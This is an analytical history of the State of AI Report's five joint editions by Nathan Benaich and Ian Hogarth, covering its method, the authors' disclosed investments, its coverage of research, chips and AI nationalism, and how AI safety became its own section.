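# The State of AI Report under Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, 2018 to 2022

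## What the report was and how it was made

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, two technology investors in London, started it in June 2018 and wrote five editions together, the last in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each edition has more than a hundred slides on the past year in AI research, business and politics, and ends with a short list of predictions for the next twelve months.

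The report was modelled on the yearly decks on internet trends by Mary Meeker, an American investor. Her decks were long and full of charts, and had a wide following in the technology industry. Benaich and Hogarth (2018) thanked her "for the inspiration" at the end of their first deck, *State of AI*. Like hers, the report was free. The Orchard, writing for the music industry in 2019, told its readers that they could read, download and share it for free. By 2022 the launch post, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* by Benaich and Hogarth (2022), carried a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the work if they credit it.

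### The authors

Benaich studied biology at Williams College in the United States and took a PhD at Cambridge in computational and experimental cancer biology. When the first edition came out, he had just set up Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, and was also a venture partner at another firm, Point Nine Capital. He had also founded RAAIS, a community for people working on AI. The third edition of the *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) describes Air Street as a firm that invests in "AI-first" technology and life science companies, meaning companies with AI at the centre of what they do.

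Hogarth read engineering at Cambridge and specialised in machine learning. For his Masters project he built a computer vision system to classify images of breast cancer biopsies. He then co-founded Songkick, a concert service with 17 million monthly users, and ran it until early 2016. After that he became an angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies. According to his biographies in the decks, he had invested in over 30 start-ups by 2018, more than 60 by 2020 and more than 100 by 2021. By 2020 he was also a visiting professor at University College London, working with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, and chaired Phasecraft, a quantum software company. By 2022 he had co-founded Plural, an investment platform for European start-ups. In 2018 he wrote "AI Nationalism", an essay on governments that treat AI companies, researchers and chips as national strategic assets. The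 essay gave the report's politics section its running theme.

Benaich and Hogarth both had technical training, but neither was a working AI researcher. They chose AI companies to invest in, which helped them see developments in the field early but made it awkward for them to judge the field.

### The five editions

| Edition | Published | Slides | Sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 June 2018 | about 156 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions |
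| 2019 | 28 June 2019 | just over 130 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, China, Predictions |
| 2020 | 1 October 2020 | 177 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions |
| 2021 | 12 October 2021 | 188 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions |
| 2022 | 11 October 2022 | 113, plus a closing cover | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Predictions |

The 2018 length is a count from the PDF of *State of AI Report 2018* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018), which has its predictions on page 152 and four more slides after them. Hogarth advertised the 2019 deck on Twitter as "130 slides", but its predictions are on page 131, so the true number is a little higher. *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019) is dated 28 June on the report's website but 26 June in the 2020 deck.

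The move from summer to autumn publication matters more. The third edition, in 2020, was the first to appear in October, as later editions did, and it came fifteen months after the second. The predictions that Benaich and Hogarth had made for "the next 12 months" therefore had an extra three months to come true before they graded them.

China had its own section for one year, covering research, hardware and deployment together. After that, it was again covered in other sections, with Chinese universities under Talent and Chinese chipmakers under Politics. In *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) dropped the Talent section, gave AI safety its own section for the first time, and shortened the slide deck by two-fifths. They moved some of the Talent material to other sections. In 2021 they had worried under Talent about university groups that could not afford enough computing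 power, and in 2022 they opened the Politics summary with the same concern in stronger terms.

### How a slide works

The report is a series of slides, most of which have a headline that states a claim, a sentence or two of supporting text, a chart or diagram that fills much of the space, and a few bullet points with more detail. Someone can read just the headlines in about ten minutes and get a loose argument from them.

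In the headline of a 2020 research slide, Hogarth and Benaich claim that AI research is less open than readers suppose, because only 15% of papers come with their code. The chart plots the share of papers with public code by date of publication, from 2017 to 2020. Below it, they explain that publishing code lets other people check the work, and add that the share has hardly moved since mid-2016 and that academic groups publish code more often than companies do. They name OpenAI and DeepMind among those that do not release all of their code. They conclude that all this "points to centralization of AI talent and compute as a huge problem". A chart about code does little to support that conclusion by itself, and the slide has no room for the argument connecting the two. Many slides similarly present a solid number and then an opinion in the same typeface.

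Arithmetic also suffers in the slide format. Another 2020 slide estimates the cost of training GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released that year. Hogarth and Benaich start from a rule of thumb of about $1 for every 1,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which gives $175 million for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. They write that the model "could have cost tens of millions to train", then give a likely budget of $10 million, which they credit to "experts". The three figures are inconsistent, and the slide gives no basis for choosing between them. Whitehead (2020), in *The State of AI 2020*, nevertheless quoted the whole passage on the blog of PolyAI, a London company that builds conversational software, as evidence of the "vast costs" of training.

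The early slides had less text. Much of the 2018 politics section consists of one chart under a one-line headline, such as "Wages have lagged the increase in jobs", with no commentary. By 2020, most headlines had full sentences under them. The opening before the first research slide had also grown to include two slides of definitions for newcomers, a one-page executive summary, and a scorecard for the previous year's predictions.

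### How the authors chose their material

Benaich and Hogarth set out no sampling method. From the first edition on, they asked readers to take the report as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen", and in the closing slides they called it a snapshot of "all the things that caught our attention". Their stated purpose was to start an informed conversation about AI, and good judgment may well serve that purpose better than a systematic method. But selecting material this way limits what the report can show. If one edition has more slides on military drones than the last, that could be because there were more military drones or because Benaich and Hogarth had become more interested in them. The systematic measurements in the slides often come from other sources. For example, the 2018 slides on public attitudes to automation reproduce surveys by the Pew Research Center and the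 Brookings Institution.

The report reflects their own interests. Benaich trained as a biologist, and proteins, RNA, microscopy and drug screens take up a long run of research slides in both the 2020 and 2021 editions. In the launch post for the 2021 edition, Benaich and Hogarth (2021) switch to the first person singular when they reach biology. The speaker, plainly Benaich because he calls Hogarth his friend, is "personally excited" about what would come after protein folding.

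Past predictions also influenced the choice of material. The 2021 research section opens with a slide headed "2020 Prediction: Vision Transformers", on image-recognition systems that Benaich and Hogarth had correctly expected to do well. Another slide with a similar heading covers DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. The 2022 research section begins with three consecutive slides on DeepMind's work in mathematics and materials science, because a year earlier they had predicted a DeepMind breakthrough in the physical sciences. These were all real results that most surveys of the year would have included. But the research section never opens with a comparable run of slides on a failed forecast, so the body of the report makes their predictions look more accurate than the scorecard does.

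### Reviewers, contributors and assistants

Other people read the decks before publication. In 2020 Benaich and Hogarth thanked nine reviewers: Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI; Jeff Ding, a scholar of China's AI industry; Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla; and Chip Huyen, Rebecca Kagan, Moritz Müller-Freitag, Torsten Reil, Charlotte Stix and Nu (Claire) Wang. The slide on unpublished code suggests that Clark's involvement did not win OpenAI favourable treatment. The 2021 deck, *State of AI Report* by Hogarth and Benaich (2021), thanks fourteen people, among them Sebastian Ruder, Jaime Teevan and Markus Anderljung. The 2022 deck thanks six, including Miles Brundage and Elena Samuylova, for "critical review". Karpathy and Müller-Freitag appear in all three lists. The lists don't include what each person read or what changed as a result, so they are evidence of little more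 than that knowledgeable people saw the slides.

In the 2020 edition, Hogarth and Benaich announced "several invited content contributions" from well-known and "up-and-coming" companies and research groups. This brought in material that two investors could not have produced by themselves, but it also meant that organisations in the field were helping to write a survey of it. The introduction to the 2021 deck has no such announcement, though that year's launch post still thanks "Contributors" alongside reviewers. Every edition from 2018 on closes with a request for feedback.

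From 2021, Benaich and Hogarth sought steadier help. Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in machine learning at the École normale supérieure in Paris, joined as research assistant for that edition and stayed for the next. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student in AI at Cambridge who had been a research student at the Montreal institute Mila and a software engineer at Airbnb, joined in 2022. Benaich and Hogarth credited him "particularly" with help on AI safety, which first had its own section that year. The credit line, which had listed only Benaich and Hogarth through 2021, listed all four as producers in 2022.

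### What the authors declared

A short conflict-of-interest slide near the end of each deck discloses that the authors invest in or advise, personally or through funds, "a number of private and public companies" whose work they cite. The wording hardly changes between editions, but the names listed after it change a good deal.

The 2018 report listed eighteen companies in which Benaich, Hogarth or both had holdings, without separating one author's from the other's. Ten were start-ups: Accelerated Dynamics, Avidbots, GTN.ai, Kheiron Medical, LabGenius, Mapillary, Optimal Labs, Ravelin, Tractable and TwentyBN. The other eight were Alphabet, NVIDIA, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, Baidu, Amazon and Alibaba, which were most of the large companies in the report. The report also had separate slides on the rapid growth of NVIDIA's data-centre sales and of its market value.

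The 2020 slide splits the list by author. Hogarth declared Chorus.ai, ComplyAdvantage, Disperse, Faculty, LabGenius and PostEra. Benaich, together with Air Street Capital, declared Graphcore, LabGenius, Niantic, ONI, PolyAI, Secondmind, Tractable and ZOE. None of the eight big listed companies from 2018 appears. In 2021 Hogarth's entry lists Anthropic, ClipDrop, Faculty AI and LabGenius. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic that year, and the 2021 report both covered the company and made a prediction about it. The last joint edition, *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2022), lists Anthropic and the German defence company Helsing for Hogarth, and for Benaich gives a link to Air Street's portfolio page. The link is a weaker disclosure than a list because readers have to work out which portfolio companies appear in the deck, and a live web page may not show what the firm held in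 October 2022.

PolyAI is a fair test of how much the holdings mattered. Slide 23 of the 2020 deck reports that its ConveRT model beat Google's much larger BERT at picking the right reply in a conversation, 68.2% to 24.0%, with a file of 59 megabytes against 1.3 gigabytes. The headline limits the claim to "some use cases", and the slide usefully balanced a run of others on ever bigger models by showing that small ones can win at narrow tasks. But the declaration that Benaich owned part of PolyAI comes on slide 175, and Whitehead was soon telling PolyAI's readers how "thrilled" the company was to feature twice. Benaich and Hogarth chose what interested them rather than following a rule, so nobody outside can tell whether a company without an Air Street investment would have had the same slot.

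Benaich and Hogarth also cited their own holdings as evidence when grading their predictions. The 2020 report marks as correct the forecast that new language-technology companies would raise $100 million, and it counts Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage among them. These two account for $95 million of some $720 million, so the prediction would have been correct without them. The overlap matters more in the 2022 report, which revisits six older predictions. For two of them, the only evidence for a "Yes" is a company in which Hogarth had invested, Anthropic in one case and Helsing in the other. However, the same report marks as a failure the prediction that Anthropic would become a "third pole" of research into human-level AI. Readers could work all this out from the conflicts slide, which is more than many industry surveys allow, but the slide gave no figure for the size of any stake.

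### The end of the partnership

In June 2023 the British government announced, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that Hogarth would chair a new AI safety research body with an initial £100 million of public money. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023). Tech Monitor called him a long-time investor in AI. His declared stake in Anthropic, which builds the kind of model the taskforce was to study, dates from eight months earlier and does not show what he held when he took the post. The next edition of the report came out on 12 October 2023 with only Benaich's name on the cover. In *State of AI Report*, Benaich (2023) credited the work to himself and the Air Street Capital team, which by then included Sebbouh.

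## What the report said about research, industry and politics, and how it was received

From 2018 to 2022, one argument linked the report's sections on research, industry and politics. AI systems improved largely because researchers trained bigger models on more data. Bigger models needed more computing power, which enriched the few companies that supply it, and governments then began to fight over those companies. Benaich and Hogarth never laid out this argument on a single slide, and much of their material is unrelated to it. But it explains why the report, which started with photographs of skin cancer in 2018, covered Taiwan at length by 2020.

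### Research: bigger models, then more data

Benaich and Hogarth opened the research section of their first report, in 2018, with transfer learning, which means retraining a model built for one task to do another. Their example was a Google network that had learned to recognise everyday objects from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Researchers retrained it on 129,450 clinical images covering 2,032 skin diseases, and it then judged dangerous lesions better than most of the 21 Stanford dermatologists tested. Benaich and Hogarth saw reuse as a step towards more general AI because a model that had already learned from many problems would need fewer examples for the next one.

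In 2019 they described how researchers were applying the idea to language, by pretraining models on large amounts of ordinary text and then adapting them to particular tasks, such as answering questions. Most of these models were transformers, networks built on "attention" layers that learn which parts of an input matter most. GPT-3, the main language model in the 2020 edition, could often do a new task from a few examples, without being adapted to it. Hogarth and Benaich also showed that its performance was uneven. On a new test of 57 subjects, it answered 69% of the questions on US foreign policy correctly but only 26% of those on college chemistry, about what guessing would score.

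Their slide on what GPT-3 cost to train gives three inconsistent figures and shows the risk of reducing a source to a headline. Hogarth and Benaich say only that their rule of thumb, $1 for every 1,000 parameters, rests on "variables released by Google et al." The rule must depend on an assumed price for computing and an assumed amount of training text, but the slide gives neither. Training costs rise with the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. The 2022 edition describes two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, that took the same amount of computation to train although Gopher was four times the size. The 2020 rule would price Gopher at $280 million and Chinchilla at $70 million. The headline, that training such models costs millions of dollars, is true on any of the slide's figures, but anyone who needed the actual number for a budget or a policy paper could not have got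 it from the slide.

On another slide in the same run, Hogarth and Benaich report that cutting the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 1% would cost over "one hundred billion billion dollars", roughly a million times the world's annual output. The estimate depends almost entirely on the condition that this be done "without major new research breakthroughs". Three slides later they note that the computation needed to reach a given ImageNet score had halved every 16 months since 2012. By the next edition, the best system's error had fallen to about 9%.

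That improvement came partly from transformers, which had spread well beyond language by 2021. Google's researchers applied them to pictures by cutting each picture into small square patches and feeding these in as a sequence, like the words of a sentence. Hogarth and Benaich found transformers in speech recognition, 3D scanning and chemistry, and at Britain's National Grid, where one cut the error in hour-ahead forecasts of electricity demand by more than half. They also reported an extreme test of the 2018 idea of reuse. Researchers took GPT-2, a model trained only on text, retrained less than 0.1% of its parameters, and got strong results on quite different tasks.

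Hogarth and Benaich gave a slide to evidence that the transformer was not simply the better design. Researchers at Google had pretrained an older type of network, called a convolutional network, in the same way as transformers, and it beat a leading transformer on seven of eight language tasks. Pretraining apparently accounted for some of the success that had been credited to the transformer's design, though transformers were still better at connecting distant parts of a text.

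The 2021 edition also had a slide on diffusion models, which few people outside the field had heard of and which at the time beat other methods on only a few benchmarks. Researchers add random noise to an image in steps until nothing recognisable is left, and train the model to undo each step. The model can then start from pure noise and work back to a new image. A year later, diffusion models were behind DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions. Hogarth and Benaich called diffusion models the undisputed leaders at that task.

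Hogarth and Benaich were less good at judging the speed of progress. In 2021 they told readers not to expect language models to help with their maths tests, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 had scored between 3% and 7% on a set of competition problems. A computer science doctoral student who wasn't especially interested in maths had scored 40%. The slide was accurate about the models it covered, but within a year Google's Minerva reached 50.3%. Forecasters had expected the best score in 2022 to be 13%.

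DeepMind's research on Chinchilla challenged earlier OpenAI work suggesting that, as computing power grew, developers should increase a model's size faster than the amount of text used to train it. DeepMind's researchers concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate, which meant that the big models of the day had been trained on far too little text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and outperformed the larger Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion. Hogarth and Benaich concluded that "perhaps model scale is not all that you need". Their slide on Chinchilla lists Gopher at 230 billion parameters, but another slide lists it at 280 billion. Only the second figure fits their statement that Chinchilla was four times smaller.

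They were also struck by how fast outsiders copied the big laboratories. They wrote in one headline that GPT-3 stayed "closed for 14 months" before the open-source community caught up. That period ends with the release of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. On the same timeline, OPT, an open model the size of GPT-3, appears only after almost two years.

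### Industry: drugs and chips

Hogarth and Benaich followed drug discovery more closely than any other industry. In 2020 they reported the first clinical trial of a drug designed with AI, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder from the British company Exscientia and Japan's Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma. The companies' software generated tens of millions of candidate molecules and ranked them, and chemists made and tested only 350, about a fifth of the usual number. By October 2021 Exscientia had three such drugs in human trials and had listed on NASDAQ at a valuation of more than $3 billion. Recursion, an American company that finds drugs by running computer vision on microscope images of cells, had raised $436 million when it listed that April.

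In 2022 Hogarth and Benaich counted 18 drugs from "AI-first" companies in clinical trials, "up from 0 in 2020", though their 2020 deck contradicts the zero. The 18 includes drugs in these companies' pipelines regardless of how much AI contributed to their design. The next slide puts the average time from first trial to approval at 10.5 years, so even a successful drug that entered trials in 2020 would not normally reach patients before about 2030. By 2022 the companies had shown that they could find candidates with less laboratory work and persuade investors to pay for trials, but nobody yet knew whether their drugs worked better than others.

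On the next slide, Hogarth and Benaich write that recruiting a patient for a trial costs $6,500 on average, but that the real figure is closer to $19,500 because 30% of patients drop out. This sum doesn't add up either, since a 30% dropout rate would by itself raise the cost to about $9,300. The original source may well have had a good reason for the higher figure, but the slide doesn't include one.

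The medical slides covered failures as well as successes. In 2020 Benaich and Hogarth described an AI system that read mammograms more accurately than radiologists. A year later they gave as much space to a review for the UK National Screening Committee, which found that 94% of the breast-screening systems it examined were less accurate than a single radiologist. They also called attempts to diagnose Covid-19 from chest scans "a universal clinical failure". They included both findings even though they had invested in medical AI and so had some reason to leave them out.

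For most of the period, the main question about chips was whether anyone could challenge NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) trained most AI models. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth listed more than thirty start-ups designing AI chips. In 2020 they reported that machines from one of these start-ups, Graphcore, in which Benaich had declared a stake, could match NVIDIA systems on one image-recognition task at about a twelfth of the price. They added that the comparison left out the cost of moving to a new platform and learning its tools.

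Two years later, Hogarth and Benaich presented a count of research papers by the chips their authors had used. NVIDIA's GPUs appeared 90 times as often as the chips of the start-ups Graphcore, Habana, Cerebras, SambaNova and Cambricon combined, 78 times as often as Google's own AI chip, the TPU, and 23 times as often as FPGAs, a type of chip that buyers can rewire for different jobs. The summary at the front of the deck gives NVIDIA's lead as "20-100x", right after a question about whether the start-ups had made a dent. The low end of that range comes from the comparison with FPGAs, while the lead over the start-ups was near the high end.

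A count like this measures which chips researchers could get and chose to name in print. A paper that used one graphics card for a weekend counts as much as one that used thousands for months. The count omits work that companies never publish and the computing that runs finished products, so it probably understates chips like the TPU that a company uses heavily in-house. It also lags behind the market, since the NVIDIA card that appeared most often in 2022 had been on sale since 2017. But it is good evidence of habit. Researchers write software for the chips they know and pass it on to colleagues and students, so a rival with a faster chip still has to persuade them to start again.

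At the rate of its latest quarter, NVIDIA was also selling about $13 billion of data-centre chips a year, more than the combined valuation of the three leading start-ups. Hogarth and Benaich noted that the three start-ups did not publish their revenue.

### Politics: "AI Nationalism" and the decks

In June 2018, the month of the report's first edition, Hogarth argued in *AI Nationalism* that if a few companies control what everyone needs to build AI, governments will want those companies at home. He predicted that machine learning would upset the balance between countries by creating huge businesses while destroying millions of jobs, by changing how wars are fought, and eventually by speeding up science. He thought the last was perhaps the most destabilising, since a country ahead in AI might be the first to build, say, a working fusion reactor. Governments would respond by protecting their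 own AI companies, and the race between them would speed up AI development.

Hogarth listed nine things a state can do, starting with what governments did most often, which was paying for research. Blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships came near the end, and nationalising companies came last. He expected governments to use the measures at the bottom of the list much more. He also argued that chips were the weakest part of China's strategy, and that Taiwan and the Korean peninsula would become more dangerous as a result.

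Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He found it hard to believe that Britain would not be better off if DeepMind were independent, and asked whether the government should buy it back. But he acknowledged that Google had been an excellent owner, and estimated that DeepMind would have had to raise nearly half a billion dollars to do the same work alone, which was hardly possible for a company without revenue in 2014. This weakens his example, because a government that had blocked the sale might have kept the company British but lost most of its achievements.

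Hogarth did not welcome what he predicted. "Nationalism is a dangerous path," he wrote, and he wanted AI to end up as a global public good under a non-profit body, something between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He argued that smaller countries such as Britain should protect their AI companies for the time being, so that they would have a say when the world settled the rules. The weak point is the move from national protection to a global body. A country that has spent years building up its national champions has less reason to hand anything over, and Hogarth explains little about why it would.

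Hogarth raised an objection from the China scholar Jeff Ding that the industry did not divide neatly into national camps, since American and Chinese investors were increasingly backing each other's start-ups and foreign shareholders owned large stakes in Tencent and Alibaba. Hogarth answered that the economic and military stakes would override these ties. He was largely right about trade and takeovers. He also predicted that the US government would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon because it would want them strong against China, but the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020.

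The decks covered the prediction much more than the remedy. In 2020 Hogarth and Benaich put "AI Nationalism" in the headings of several slides and credited the essay with foreseeing that governments would question foreign takeovers of AI companies. Germany had just lowered the foreign stake that triggers a review from 25% to 10% for robotics, AI and chip companies, and Britain had given itself the power to examine mergers involving AI companies with as little as £1 million in revenue. The trend was older than the essay, though. Hogarth himself had listed France's announcement, in January 2018, that takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. On another 2020 slide, he and Benaich listed seven cross-border bids and wrote that governments had blocked the vast majority. Governments had blocked five, three of them before the essay came out, and the targets were chip companies and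 their suppliers rather than laboratories like DeepMind.

The best example was Arm, the British company whose chip designs are in over 95% of smartphones. When NVIDIA agreed to buy it in 2020, Hermann Hauser, who helped found Arm, objected that Britain would lose jobs and that Arm would no longer be neutral between NVIDIA and its competitors. He also warned that the American government would gain the power to decide who could use Arm's designs. Hogarth and Benaich thought his opposition was significant because European investors had until then mostly welcomed American companies buying their start-ups. By 2022 opposition from governments and competitors had ended the deal.

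The essay mentions Taiwan in one sentence, but the reports later treated it as a separate subject. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, got 60% of its sales from the United States in 2020. It stopped taking orders from Huawei, the Chinese phone maker, that May because of new American export rules. Hogarth and Benaich reported that China set up a $29 billion chip fund and that two Chinese chipmakers hired more than 100 TSMC engineers, offering up to two and a half times their pay. American senators proposed $22 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and a year later the figure was $52 billion. But Hogarth and Benaich doubted that spending could make countries independent in chips. The United States and Europe had together set aside about $200 billion, while a fully self-sufficient supply chain could cost more than $1 trillion up front.

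The report's claims about military AI became stronger than its evidence supported. Hogarth had written that he meant "arms race" mainly as a figure of speech. In 2020 he and Benaich described a simulated dogfight in which an AI pilot beat a human one 5–0, using the same general method that DeepMind had applied to board games, and said that the real-world effect of military AI was "not yet clear". In the summary of the 2021 edition, they wrote that "AI is now literally an arms race". They cited Israel's use of a drone swarm in Gaza, which relied on AI methods "of unknown technical description", and an American spy plane on which an AI system ran the radar. Both are evidence that armed forces had started to use AI, but a race would also require each side to be reacting to the other, and the evidence for that in the slides is mostly speeches and budgets.

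The United States was competing with China in AI, but its lead depended heavily on people from China. In the talent slides of 2020, Hogarth and Benaich reported that 29% of the authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had earned their first degree in China, and that more than half of that group had then moved to the United States. Almost 90% of those who earned a doctorate there stayed to work.

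Much of the politics section covered subjects other than rivalry between states. In 2020 it began with several slides on facial recognition, which included the cases of two men whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a faulty match. One of them, Michael Oliver, had tattooed arms, unlike the man in the video. In 2021 Hogarth and Benaich examined the European Union's proposed AI Act in detail. They called it a step in the right direction, but doubted that regulators could check systems for fairness when researchers had not agreed on how to measure it.

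### How others received it

Hogarth's essay is easier to trace in other people's writing than the decks are. The Next Web (2018), a technology news site, had cited him as an "AI expert" by 26 June, three days before the first edition appeared. Clifford, in his newsletter *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, called the essay "superb" and was especially interested in the idea of "AI client states", countries that would come to depend on American or Chinese systems. Clifford was hardly neutral, since Hogarth thanks him in the essay for his comments. Hogarth also thanks Jack Clark and Jeff Ding, who both later reviewed the 2020 deck, so much of the early support came from a small circle.

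In April 2019 an article in the British magazine New Statesman (2019) on the rivalry between the United States and China credited Hogarth with predicting AI nationalism. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, later applied the term to the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in which the commission declared that America "must win" the competition with China. The institute used the term to criticize how governments talked, whereas Hogarth had used it for something he expected them to do. The institute dates his essay to 2017, perhaps because he had been giving it as a talk since then.

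The decks mostly reached people who worked with AI or invested in it. Newsletters such as The Batch and Last Week in AI passed on the findings, and companies that appeared in the decks told their customers about it. In autumn 2022, Bloomberg drew on Benaich and Hogarth for an article on AI safety.

Officials and scholars who wanted figures could instead use Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report with an academic steering committee that publishes the data behind its charts. The difference matters most for comparisons over time. The 2020 deck said that 15% of AI papers came with their code. The 2021 figure was 26%, but Hogarth and Benaich explained that the rise came from a better way of counting, so the two numbers cannot show whether research had become more open. The choice of database can matter just as much. In 2022 Hogarth and Benaich reported that American authors had published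 more AI papers than Chinese ones that year. To their credit, they followed this with a slide that added a Chinese-language database and showed Chinese institutions publishing 4.5 times as many papers as American ones since 2010. An annual index has to keep to one method, but Hogarth and Benaich were investors picking out what interested them, and they were free to change methods, take sides and cover a model released two weeks earlier.

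Substantial published criticism of the five editions is hard to find, although critics had obvious targets in the loose selection, Benaich and Hogarth's stakes in companies they covered, and sums that any careful reader could check. Perhaps critics saw little point in auditing a free slide deck presented as a compilation of interesting things. The people best placed to find the mistakes were often those whom Benaich and Hogarth had asked to review it.

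## How AI safety became a section of its own

In its wider sense, "AI safety" means preventing any kind of harm from AI, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a faulty face match leading to an arrest. In its narrower sense, it means reducing the risk that very capable future systems cause a catastrophe. Until 2020 the report covered a good deal of present harm but hardly used the term. By 2022 it had a section on safety in the narrower sense.

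### Before 2021: bias, faces and one mention of safety

The first deck, from 2018, had no slide on AI alignment, the study of how to give increasingly powerful AI systems the goals people intend. Benaich and Hogarth used "safety" when discussing self-driving cars and attacks on image recognition. An attacker can make a model label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. Benaich and Hogarth called such attacks "serious safety challenges" because one had stopped a vision system from detecting pedestrians at a zebra crossing. Four other slides covered bias. The idea that AI might threaten human beings came up once, as a question in the Brookings survey of American internet users.

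In the 2019 edition, Benaich and Hogarth list oversight and surveillance among the main political questions. In 2020, the phrase "AI safety" appears on one slide out of 177, in a headline about explaining what a model has done. They describe a method that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, so a developer can see how much age or education contributed to a prediction of someone's income. The usual version assumes that the inputs are unrelated, while a newer one accounts for which input causes the other. The method helps developers find faults in a model, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

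Benaich and Hogarth gave far more space to harms that had already happened. The 2020 politics section opens with thirteen slides on ethics and misuse, nine of them on facial recognition. Clearview, an American company, had collected billions of photos from the web and licensed a search engine for faces to more than 600 law enforcement agencies. A Dutch court had stopped the government from using an automated system to detect welfare fraud. Britain had withdrawn an algorithm for grading school exams after a public outcry and evidence of bias against disadvantaged students.

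### 2021: a forecast and a survey

A year later, Hogarth and Benaich opened the politics section with twelve slides on ethics, safety and the control of AI laboratories. Only one is labelled "AI Ethics". On it, they describe how Timnit Gebru, whose research on bias they had praised in 2020, left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the paper fell short of the company's standard and that she had threatened to resign. Gebru said he had fired her. More than 2,500 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

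The next slide is about a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She had built a model to estimate when "transformative AI" might become possible, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her core assumption was that a neural network using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. The model then estimated when somebody would be both able and willing to pay to train such a network, as computing gets cheaper and algorithms become more efficient. Its median estimate was 2052.

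Researchers can measure trends in prices and efficiency, but nobody can check the assumption about the brain in the same way, and the date depends on it. If that assumption were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the date would move by about nine years on the ImageNet trend alone, in which the computation needed halves every 16 months. Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040 in August 2022. The safety section published two months later omits her model.

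The forecast also came from a small circle. Cotra's advisers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who appear a few slides later as founders of new safety organisations. Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, had invested in Amodei's company, Anthropic, and so had Hogarth. Readers could easily have taken the forecast and the new organisations as independent signs that the subject was becoming important, though these ties don't make 2052 a bad estimate.

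For broader evidence, Hogarth and Benaich cited a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. A team from Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania found that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 49% in a 2016 survey. In the slide's headline, they called this "an overwhelming majority". However, the team had defined safety as the effort to deploy AI "in ways that do not harm humanity", so a researcher worried about police cameras could support it as readily as one worried about machines escaping human control. The survey is therefore weak evidence of support for alignment research, the subject of the next slide. The researchers took a clearer position on lethal autonomous weapons, with 73% opposed to work on them.

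### Who should control a powerful laboratory

The last six of the twelve slides are about how AI laboratories govern themselves. Hogarth and Benaich write that DeepMind's founders had reportedly argued that no single company should control the kind of AI they were trying to build. The founders had been negotiating with Google, DeepMind's owner, for a non-profit legal structure, but Google refused. Oversight of DeepMind's ethics also passed from an independent board to one of Google's own. In his 2018 essay, Hogarth had treated Google's ownership of DeepMind mainly as a loss for Britain, but here he and Benaich were concerned with who would oversee the company if it succeeded.

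Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which would study how to make large models more reliable and easier to understand. The company raised $124 million and registered as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit. It also planned to give a committee with no connection to the company or its backers the final say on who sat on its board.

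OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind a commercial service. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had gathered on a chat server in July 2020, trained smaller models of the same type and gave them away, along with 800 gigabytes of text for training others. Its members argued that companies have "explicit incentives to downplay risks" and that outside safety researchers needed models to study. By August 2021 people were downloading the group's models more than 500,000 times a month. BigScience, a year-long workshop led by the company Hugging Face, also planned to release everything it made, but it was more formally organised, with 600 researchers and the use of a French government supercomputer.

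Anthropic and EleutherAI both gave safety as a reason for their work, but their methods conflict. If anyone can download a model, independent researchers can examine it, but people who want to misuse it can download it too, and nobody can take it back. A closed laboratory avoids that problem, but everyone else has to trust its board. Hogarth and Benaich called EleutherAI's aims "noble" and Anthropic a potential "third pole" of research into human-level AI, but did not address the conflict.

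### Counting the researchers

Hogarth and Benaich relied heavily on headcounts to show that the field was too small. They published four versions in two years.

| Where | Number | Who | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 executive summary | Fewer than 50 | Full-time researchers at the major AI labs | AI safety |
| 2021 alignment slides | Fewer than 100 | Researchers at seven leading organisations, industrial and academic | Long-term alignment only |
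| 2022 safety slide | About 300 | Full-time researchers, with no limit to particular organisations | AI safety |
| 2022 launch post | About 300 | Researchers at large AI labs | AI safety |

The 2021 figures came from the team's own research, and the slides include no counting method. The omission matters because it is hard to define who is a safety researcher. Someone at Anthropic who trains a language model so that a colleague can study its flaws might or might not count. Hogarth and Benaich put 42% of Anthropic's staff in alignment, the highest share of any organisation they counted, while DeepMind had the largest team. The two totals for 2021 may both be right, since the higher one includes academic groups and may include part-time work.

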